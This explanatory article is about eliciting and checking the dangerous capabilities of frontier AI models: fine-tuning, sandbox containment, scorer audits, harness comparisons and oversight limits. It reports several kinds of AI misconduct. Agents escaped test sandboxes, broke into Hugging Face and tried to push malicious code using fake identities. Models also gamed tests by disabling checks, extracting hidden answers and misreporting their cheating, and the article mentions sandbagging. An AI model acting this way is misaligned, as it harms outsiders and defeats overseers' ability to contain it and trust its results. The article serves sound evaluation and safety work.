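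Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticised this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains more broadly about weak elicitation. In one example, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic check.

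The main counterexample is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The training included biology tasks related to creating threats, with web access, and hacking challenges that the model attempted as an agent. The resulting versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold. METR (2025) was among the outside reviewers who saw an early draft of the method.

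OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that anyone can modify a model once its weights are public, so a proper test has to include fine-tuned versions. By the same reasoning, closed models may not need this test, since most attackers cannot retrain them. That argument is reasonable for novice attackers, but weaker if a state might steal the weights or if the developer sells a fine-tuning service. It does not apply to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because fine-tuning is then needed to measure the abilities the model already has.

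One reader told Adler that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the model is released, because people keep building better scaffolds. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and do not seem to test those either.

The expert work and time required are a more serious obstacle for outside testers. Experts have to write good examples for each subject, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A few days could be enough to train on a handful of examples, but probably not to run a programme like the one for gpt-oss. The developer is therefore in a much better position to run such a programme.

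Developers had only partly changed their practice by 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and lists tests without safeguards, or with fewer refusals, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It lists task-specific fine-tuning at none of the nine. Its entries on elicitation come from the companies' own reports, so it would have missed any fine-tuning that a company kept private. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

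The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely attackers could do. It lists fine-tuning as only one example, alongside prompts, tools and scaffolds, which leaves companies room to rely on the other methods.

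## Containing the test and checking the runs

Strong tools, large budgets and reduced safeguards raise a model's score in a ceiling test, but they also make the model more likely to cheat or act outside the test. A tester with a stronger harness therefore has to contain the agent and check that its successes and failures are real. In July 2026, agents acted outside their tests at both OpenAI and AISI.

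### The OpenAI and AISI incidents

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet but let agents install software through an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited weaknesses in that service to get online. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test, and took some private data.

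According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI first said that the models had obtained test solutions from a Hugging Face database. OpenAI's August report adds that the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already used the benchmark's public code to work out the secret string that counts as the answer. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the string, but OpenAI's version checked only the string itself. The weak scorer undermined the result more than the break-in did.

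Agents working on different tasks also left messages for one another and shared what they had found. Their attempts were no longer independent, so the usual arithmetic for repeated attempts did not apply to the scores.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how far it went. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It now requires monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they have to pause the run. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and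 testing. The company had its strongest models try to break out of them.

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

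These figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do so elsewhere, because one agent took most of the out-of-scope actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left online.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

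That last check matters because impossible tasks contributed to both incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. The agent sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

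Persistence is a related problem. METR has suggested telling agents not to give up early, which may well raise scores. But the main cause of OpenAI's incident was agents that put very large amounts of reasoning into their tasks. An agent given that instruction needs an acceptable way to report that a task looks impossible.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around ExploitGym, and found that attack rates could be more than a hundred times lower in the ordinary ChatGPT harness. A ceiling test usually removes the protections such a harness provides, so it needs stronger containment than the product does.

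### Building the sandbox

Mistakes can open a sandbox as easily as attacks can. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which Irregular told models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes between agents that escape, tests that somebody accidentally connects to the internet, and tests with deliberate internet access. He told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that these cases all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

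For the test of the ransom gang, reasonable precautions would be:

- Give each attempt its own virtual machine and its own copy of the network, with no shared service through which attempts could exchange messages.
- Block outside connections at a point the agent cannot control, then have someone try to get out before the test starts.
- Use invented passwords, and names that don't belong to any real website or company.
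- Tell the agent which machines it may attack, which it must leave alone, and how to report a task that looks impossible.
- Watch the runs as they happen, and give someone on duty the authority to stop them.

Clear rules help, but they can't replace the technical barriers. The rules also must be no stricter than the tester intends. In one test, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told agents not to look up more information about a software flaw. It later allowed them to download the program's source code, since human researchers would often do the same. Under the old rule, an agent that complied could have failed because it lacked the code, while one that ignored the rule succeeded.

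### Whether to allow live internet access

Real attackers use the internet to find tools and documentation, so an offline test may understate what they could do with a model. But internet access can harm outsiders, and it can give the agent answers it would not have in a real attack.

CAISI looked for such leaks in its own test records. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by looking up a published solution, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two of 498 tasks by reading a later version of the program that already had the fix. Those two tasks account for only 0.4 percentage points of its score, but these were models from 2025, and CAISI's search may have missed cases.

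The agents mostly used the internet to install software, so CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline and to limit internet access in its cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. These limits remove most of the leaked answers and keep the tests almost as realistic. They are less reliable for containing agents, because software installation was the route that OpenAI's agents used.

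A saved copy of the software and documentation, stored inside the sandbox with no live connection, is safer still. The tester can use practice runs to see which legitimate files the agent tries to download, then add them to the copy and run the practice tasks again. The agent still can't discover a tool that nobody thought to include. The gang probably loses little from this, because its specification already lists the tools and documents, but a state attacker who searches for obscure weaknesses would lose more.

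Some tests need the live web, such as a test of how well an agent finds information about a real company. The tester then has to accept more risk and watch the runs closely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

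### Successes that aren't real

An agent kept offline can still cheat with what is in the sandbox. CAISI found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed five SWE-bench tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. In one, it disabled the check that was failing. In a cyber test, some models knocked the target server offline without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit, and the scorer counted this as a success.

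Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, and more capable models did not clearly do so more often. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

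How a tester counts cheating can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The table gives the 50% time horizon under three ways of counting runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
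|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding runs with cheating removes the evidence on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. To judge whether Sol could automate AI research, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

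In a dangerous-capability test, cheating may be evidence of what an agent can do. OpenAI's agents gained nothing on ExploitGym by breaking into Hugging Face, but they showed they could break into a real company's systems. A tester should remove such a run from the score but still report what the agent did.

Even honest work that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 of these fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's approval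 rate by 0.68. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

Only some of the rejected fixes were false successes. Maintainers turned those down because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and turned down others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Both kinds of problem matter to a company that wants to use the agent, but an attacker needs only code that works. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better elicitation might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

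### Failures that aren't real

Scorers can also reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of fixes that had failed the tests, and found a valid fix for only 1 of the 27 reported bugs. With so few cases, the true share of bugs with a wrongly rejected fix could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a fifth.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, has far more faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review backed by a researcher's judgment marked 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers marked 249. Some tests reject working solutions because they check for details missing from the instructions, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

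The best models score 80.3% on those tasks. If 27% to 34% of them are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score at most 73%. The leading models must therefore be passing some broken tasks, perhaps because the tests are too weak. The audit also suggests that some answers that agents kept resubmitting in AISI's budget experiment may have been correct.

### A routine for checking runs

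A tester can catch most of these errors with four checks.

1. Test the scorer on known answers. It should accept a reference solution and reject an empty submission, a plausible wrong answer and an obvious cheat. It should also accept correct answers in slightly different forms. A few such samples would have shown METR, before its runs began, that its scorer rejected correct answers over extra spaces and line breaks. Running the reference solution in the sandbox also shows that the task is possible.

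2. Read unexpected failures, such as an easy task that a strong model fails, or one that it fails in only one scaffold. Simple programs can help find them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes one that lists every command the sandbox did not recognise, which quickly exposes missing tools, and another that looks for refusals. Many failures will turn out to be real. In one of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 could query a function only a limited number of times. It used up most of its queries in an automatic script and forgot to print the results. That failure should stand, since the harness did nothing wrong. A transcript without an obvious fault can still hide deliberate underperformance.

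3. Scan every run for cheating, then have a person review what the scanner flags. CAISI got better results when it gave its scanning models the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Models also cheat in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions. A scanner that works on one model therefore needs checking on the next. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) froze its scanners before comparing them with human judgments on new transcripts, which guards against fitting a scanner to its examples.

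4. Repeat doubtful runs after fixing the fault. If the fault was in the scorer, the tester can rescore the saved answers without running the agent again.

The human review in step 3 is necessary because successful cheating is usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 successful runs involved cheating, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It would flag 18 cheats and 49 honest successes, so a tester who discarded every flagged run would lose more than two real successes for each false one removed. The scanner would also miss two cheats, so a random sample of the unflagged runs is worth reading too.

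Step 4 also needs a limit. If a model succeeds 40% of the time and the tester repeats every failure once, the score rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64% even if the tester fixes no faults. The tester should repeat a run only after identifying a fault in it, whether the run failed or succeeded.

### How the checks change a score

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs like the invoicing job, once each, and the scorer passes 40. The tester checks the runs and finds the following.

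| What the tester finds | Effect on the number of successes |
|---|---|
| 4 agents copied the fix from a newer version of the program | −4 |
| 3 agents disabled the failing check | −3 |
| The tester closes both loopholes and repeats those 7 runs; 2 succeed | +2 |
| The scorer rejected 9 correct repairs over a line break | +9 |
| 5 runs crashed because of a missing library; 4 succeed once it is installed | +4 |

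The corrected score is

40 − 7 + 2 + 9 + 4 = 48%.

Checking only the successes would have lowered the score to 35%, and checking only the failures would have raised it to 53%. A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold has a reason to check the successes more closely, and one that wants to advertise its model has a reason to do the same for the failures. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many runs of each kind to read.

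## Comparing private results with published ones

After correcting a score, a company may want to know whether its unreleased model beats a rival's published result, or a government may want to know whether its private test agrees with a system card. Either comparison is valid only if the two tests are the same in every respect except the one being compared.

### What has to match

| What must match | How a mismatch biases the comparison |
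|---|---|
| Model version | A preview or a later update may be a different model under the same name, so the error can go either way |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters lower the public version's score on dangerous tasks, so a private version without them looks more capable |
| Reasoning effort | The model at the higher setting usually gains |
| Scaffold | The model in the more suitable scaffold gains, by anything from nothing to tens of points |
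| Budget | A small cap hides more of a newer model's ability, which flatters older models |
| Tasks | Easy or leaked tasks raise a score, and broken ones usually lower it |
| Scorer | A scorer that misses cheating raises the score, and one that rejects unusual formats lowers it |
| Number of attempts | Counting any success in several attempts gives a higher score than averaging them |
| Which runs the tester reports | Picking the best run, or leaving out crashes, usually raises the score |

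METR's November 2025 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much such choices can change a single model's result. METR published the model's 50% time horizon under several treatments.

| Treatment | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Do both | About 5 hours 15 minutes |
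| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |

METR's published horizon for the earlier GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raises both models' horizons by about 28%, so the comparison barely changes if the tester leaves them out for both. But comparing the new model's adjusted horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes with GPT-5's original figure gives an apparent improvement of 52%, when the improvement is about 18% with both horizons adjusted.

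Equal token caps don't guarantee equal budgets either. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest cap METR had set until then. OpenAI's interface for the model could not return several replies to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action.

METR also calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent on every task. That horizon came to about 10 hours, a figure inflated by choosing the luckiest agent for each task after the results were known. A company that reports its best run on each task inflates its score in the same way.

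The amount of work put into a scaffold can differ too. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others.

### One name for two systems

A well-known mismatch in model version involves OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of grid puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested the released version, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, so the earlier scores don't describe the o3 that customers got. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released version, on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set.

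A model can also change while a tester is working on it. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, it warned METR that a bug might have affected the results. METR based its published figures on data it collected after that warning. A tester who had finished on 10 November could have reported different numbers under the same model name.

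Safeguards can cause similar confusion. The publicly released Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber tasks and route them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development.

The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused outside testers. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log entry. Through Anthropic's API, the same filter produced a refusal, and the tester could either retry the task on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get.

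Suppose the filter blocks 10% of a benchmark's tasks. Fable 5 solves 80% of the rest, and Opus 4.8 solves 60% of the blocked tasks. Fable 5 then scores 72% if refusals count as failures, 78% if the blocked tasks fall back to Opus 4.8, and 80% if the tester leaves them out. None of these figures measures what Fable 5 could do on the blocked tasks without the filter.

### The case for disclosing the harness

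*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that tables naming only the model can't support comparisons between models on long tasks. Testers rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant, so a difference between two scores could come from the models, the harnesses or how well each model suits its harness.

In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL. Changing the harness moved one model by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Comparing Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code with a rival's 45% in SEAL would suggest a lead of about 10 points, when the lead in SEAL was about 1 point.

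Both scores come from a leaderboard page by the company Morph. The paper does not report the reasoning effort or the number of attempts behind them, so differences in these settings may account for some of the 9.5-point gap.

It recommends that testers either run every model in one disclosed harness, or run each model in several harnesses and report how much of the variation comes from each source. In both cases, they would publish a "harness card" listing details such as the tools, time limits, memory rules, retries, checks and permissions.

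The paper also claims that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are similarly capable. To test this, the researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

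The variance of a model's scores across harnesses averaged 18.48, and the variance across models within a harness averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

The set-up accounts for much of that ratio. The researchers picked these models because a coding leaderboard had scored them almost equally, at 44.6, 45.3 and 45.4, so the variance between models was small. The variance between harnesses was large because the minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls or check the model's output. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3.

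Two models swapped order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on half-point gaps, where the models tied in one run and differed by a single task in the other. Liu and Han's tests of coding agents are evidence against the bolder claim that the harness matters more than the model, since switching the model changed the outcome of about twice as many tasks as switching the harness.

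If a harness can move a score by 5 points, nobody can interpret a 3-point lead without knowing the harness, which is reason enough to disclose it. But disclosure alone won't stop a company from trying twenty harnesses and reporting the highest score, and the paper leaves that problem open.

Disclosure also carries a risk in tests for dangerous capabilities, because attackers can download a published scaffold. A tester can avoid most of this risk by publishing the settings and keeping the code private.

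### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

Undisclosed harnesses would be less of a problem if a change of harness raised or lowered every model's score together, because the models' ranking would stay the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems at first to show that this happens. The study aimed to save money by running only some of each benchmark's tasks. It used published results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one test, Ndzomga chose the tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then used those tasks to predict the full scores of agents in the remaining scaffold.

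The predicted order was nearly right. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.80, which means that the share of pairs in the correct order was

(τ + 1) / 2 = 90%.

The predicted scores were less accurate. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.90 when Ndzomga held back one agent at a time and 0.65 when holding back a whole scaffold. These figures use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, τ was 0.73, meaning roughly 87% of pairs were in the correct order.

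Ndzomga suggests an explanation. If x is an agent's score on the chosen tasks and y is its full score in a new scaffold, then roughly

y ≈ αx + β + ε,

where α stretches the scale, β shifts it and ε is an error that differs from agent to agent. The order survives if α is positive and the errors are small compared with the gaps between agents. Predicting the score itself also requires the right α and β, which can change with the scaffold.

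The study shows that some of the tasks can rank agents much as the full benchmark does, even if the agents' scaffolds are new. But each agent is a model together with its scaffold, and it keeps that scaffold throughout. The study therefore did not test whether a model that beats another in one scaffold would still beat it if both moved to a different one.

Hardy and colleagues studied that question directly and estimated the agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web at only 0.15, though the estimate is very uncertain. Ndzomga's rank correlation on the same benchmark stayed above 0.90. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

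*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* also found that the models' ranking changed between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another, although with only 15 tasks per combination, the differences are not statistically significant.

If a private test puts one model 30 points ahead of another, the order would probably hold in most reasonable harnesses, but a 5-point lead could easily reverse. Ndzomga argues that it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on difficult tasks.

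### Crossing two models with two harnesses

A tester with access to both models and both harnesses can measure how much the models and the harnesses each contribute to a gap in scores. Suppose Model A scores 52% in its maker's harness and an outside evaluator gets 60% for Model B in the evaluator's own harness, so B appears to lead by 8 points. The evaluator then runs all four combinations of model and harness with the same tasks, scorer and budget.

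| | Maker's harness | Evaluator's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 58% |
| Model B | 53% | 60% |

B leads by 1 point in the maker's harness and 2 points in the evaluator's, an average of 1.5. The evaluator's harness adds 6 points to A's score and 7 to B's, an average of 6.5. Together these averages account for the whole gap:

60 − 52 = ½[(53 − 52) + (60 − 58)] + ½[(58 − 52) + (60 − 53)] = 1.5 + 6.5.

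About four fifths of B's apparent lead therefore comes from the harness.

The rest may be chance. In Liu and Han's tests, two models typically got different results on 26% of tasks. At that rate, with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error of B's lead in a single harness is √(0.26 / 100), or about 5.1 points. Confirming a 1.5-point lead would take more than 2,000 tasks, even with results from both harnesses.

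In a ceiling test, the evaluator would instead take each model's best score, 58% for A and 60% for B. A's maker published 52%, which understated what A could do by at least 6 points.

Often the evaluator can't get the maker's harness, but running A in the evaluator's harness is still enough to cut the gap from 8 points to 2. If A is also unreleased, the evaluator can look for a public model that the maker has tested in the maker's harness. Suppose this model, C, scores 50% in the maker's harness and 56% in the evaluator's. Adding those 6 points to A's 52% gives an estimate of 58% for A in the evaluator's harness.

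This adjustment assumes that changing the harness helps A and C equally, which may be wrong. In the grid of three models and three harnesses, moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 to GPT-5.4's. Using GLM-5.1 to adjust GPT-5.4's score would have given an estimate 4.5 points too high.

### How far academic papers lag behind

A private score may also be higher than published ones because the published tests used weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag in papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model and sets GPT-5 at 150. The numbers mean little on their own, but the differences between models are informative. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9.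 A paper's lag is

ECI of the best model available at the time of the test − ECI of the best model the paper tested.

The first version of the audit reported a median lag of 10.85 points, about 1.4 times the gap between those two Claude models. The September 2026 revision reports 10.45 points, across 12,668 papers. Starace links the older figure to 4,766 papers, but that is only the number of papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve.

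The lag depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date. For the others, the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers in the revised analysis that state a date, the median lag is just 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be more likely to use recent models. But if the other researchers ran their tests earlier than the audit assumes, the audit compares their models with ones that weren't available yet, and the headline figure is too high.

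Vague model names add to the uncertainty. If a paper lists a model only as "ChatGPT", the model counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the audit. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median lag to about 9 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this a "publication elicitation gap", but the 10.85-point figure reflects only differences between the models. Any ability that a paper missed because it used a poor prompt or no tools would widen the gap. Cost partly explains why papers use weaker setups, since a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

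Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows that many papers claim too much. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general when the researchers had tested particular models. They did not rerun the tests with newer models, so the audit does not show that any individual paper is wrong. An organisation whose private result is far above published ones should check which models and settings the papers used before concluding that its own model is exceptional.

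### What outsiders cannot check

Private tests can use newer models and stronger harnesses, but outsiders have to take more on trust. If a company keeps its tasks secret, a model is much less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't check for broken tasks. OpenAI's reviewers were able to find faults in more than a quarter of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read the tasks.

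A tester can reduce the doubt without publishing the whole test, for example by releasing a few sample tasks and letting an outside body inspect the rest. Ndzomga recommends that leaderboards publish a file with the result of every agent on every task. A private tester could do the same with anonymous task numbers, so that readers could at least check the averages and see how leaving out some tasks changes the results.

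Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but companies often set the conditions. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for technical secrets. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for these, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

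METR's assessment also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. If OpenAI had held back a much better harness, METR's time horizon estimate would have been too low, and METR might not have been able to tell from its own data.

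In 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of the first, which dealt with sabotage. METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope, and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Readers can't see the redacted passages, but they can read METR's opinion, which is based on the full report.

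In the other report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. However, the report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a survey of how the company used its models, and gave only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers can easily miss this kind of omission because no blacked-out passage marks it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

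For both reviews, METR published two versions and described the differences between them, so readers can see what changed.

When a company and an outside reviewer agree, they may be relying on the same data. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites "external testing" by METR as consistent with its own view that the model's contribution to AI research was in line with current trends. But METR worked mainly from Anthropic's own data, so its agreement is a useful second opinion on that data but adds little new evidence.

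METR also depends on companies for access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and provided access and tokens. This gives the companies some leverage, although METR still criticised Anthropic's report on automated research.

Some of these restrictions matter less once a company releases the model. METR was free to publish the parts of its OpenAI evaluation that depended only on access the public now has, and other testers can run the released model in their own harnesses. They can't do this with a restricted model such as Mythos 5. METR and AISI have tested it, but other evaluators can compare their results only with figures from Anthropic and the testers it has given access.

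## Stating what the result supports

An accurate score can still mislead if the conclusion goes further than the test. For example, a model failing 30 times does not show that it cannot help criminals, because that claim also covers people, methods and networks that nobody tested.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, divides getting from a score to a risk estimate into four steps. The tester names the harm to measure, builds a task that resembles it, gets the model to do the task as well as it can, and estimates the harm from the result. For the ransom gang, the harm might be the number of companies it could extort in a year, and the task uses the simulated office network. A better harness improves only the third step. If real companies have security staff and the simulated one doesn't, the estimate will be wrong however good the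 harness is.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

To claim that a model did a task, an evaluator needs one success that a person has checked, along with the transcript and the harness settings. Later tests can't overturn that claim, but it doesn't establish a success rate, which requires repeated attempts.

"We could not get it to do this" depends on how hard the testers tried. METR (2024) recommends the best scaffold and tools available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. The testers also need enough attempts. If all n independent attempts fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate in that harness is below

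1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is 26% for 10 attempts and 9.5% for 30. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

The claim "nobody in the stated group could" also requires a comparison between the testers and the group. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so if they fail, the terrorists probably would too. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can use whatever it publishes, just as the terrorists can. The claim therefore needs a new test whenever public methods improve. It also works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

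The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a way to get more direct evidence about novices. They attempt a simulated version of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Neither kind of evidence covers a model that deliberately underperforms, because its users' skill is then not what limits the result.

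### Leaving a safety margin

A model may be able to do more after a test as scaffolds improve and tokens get cheaper, so a developer should act before the measured ability reaches a dangerous level. The safety margin is the gap between the level that prompts action and the dangerous level. In METR's example protocol, which covers AI systems that could do harm without human help, the developer judges how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, what score would indicate that a model could cause one, and how far the score could rise after the test. The possible rise depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. Releasing the weights calls for a larger margin than keeping the model inside the company, because outsiders could fine-tune a released model.

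If a score of T is dangerous and later improvements could multiply the score by k, the developer should act at

T / k.

Suppose a time horizon of 16 hours is dangerous. If better scaffolds could double a model's horizon before the next test, and larger budgets could double it again, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 4 hours.

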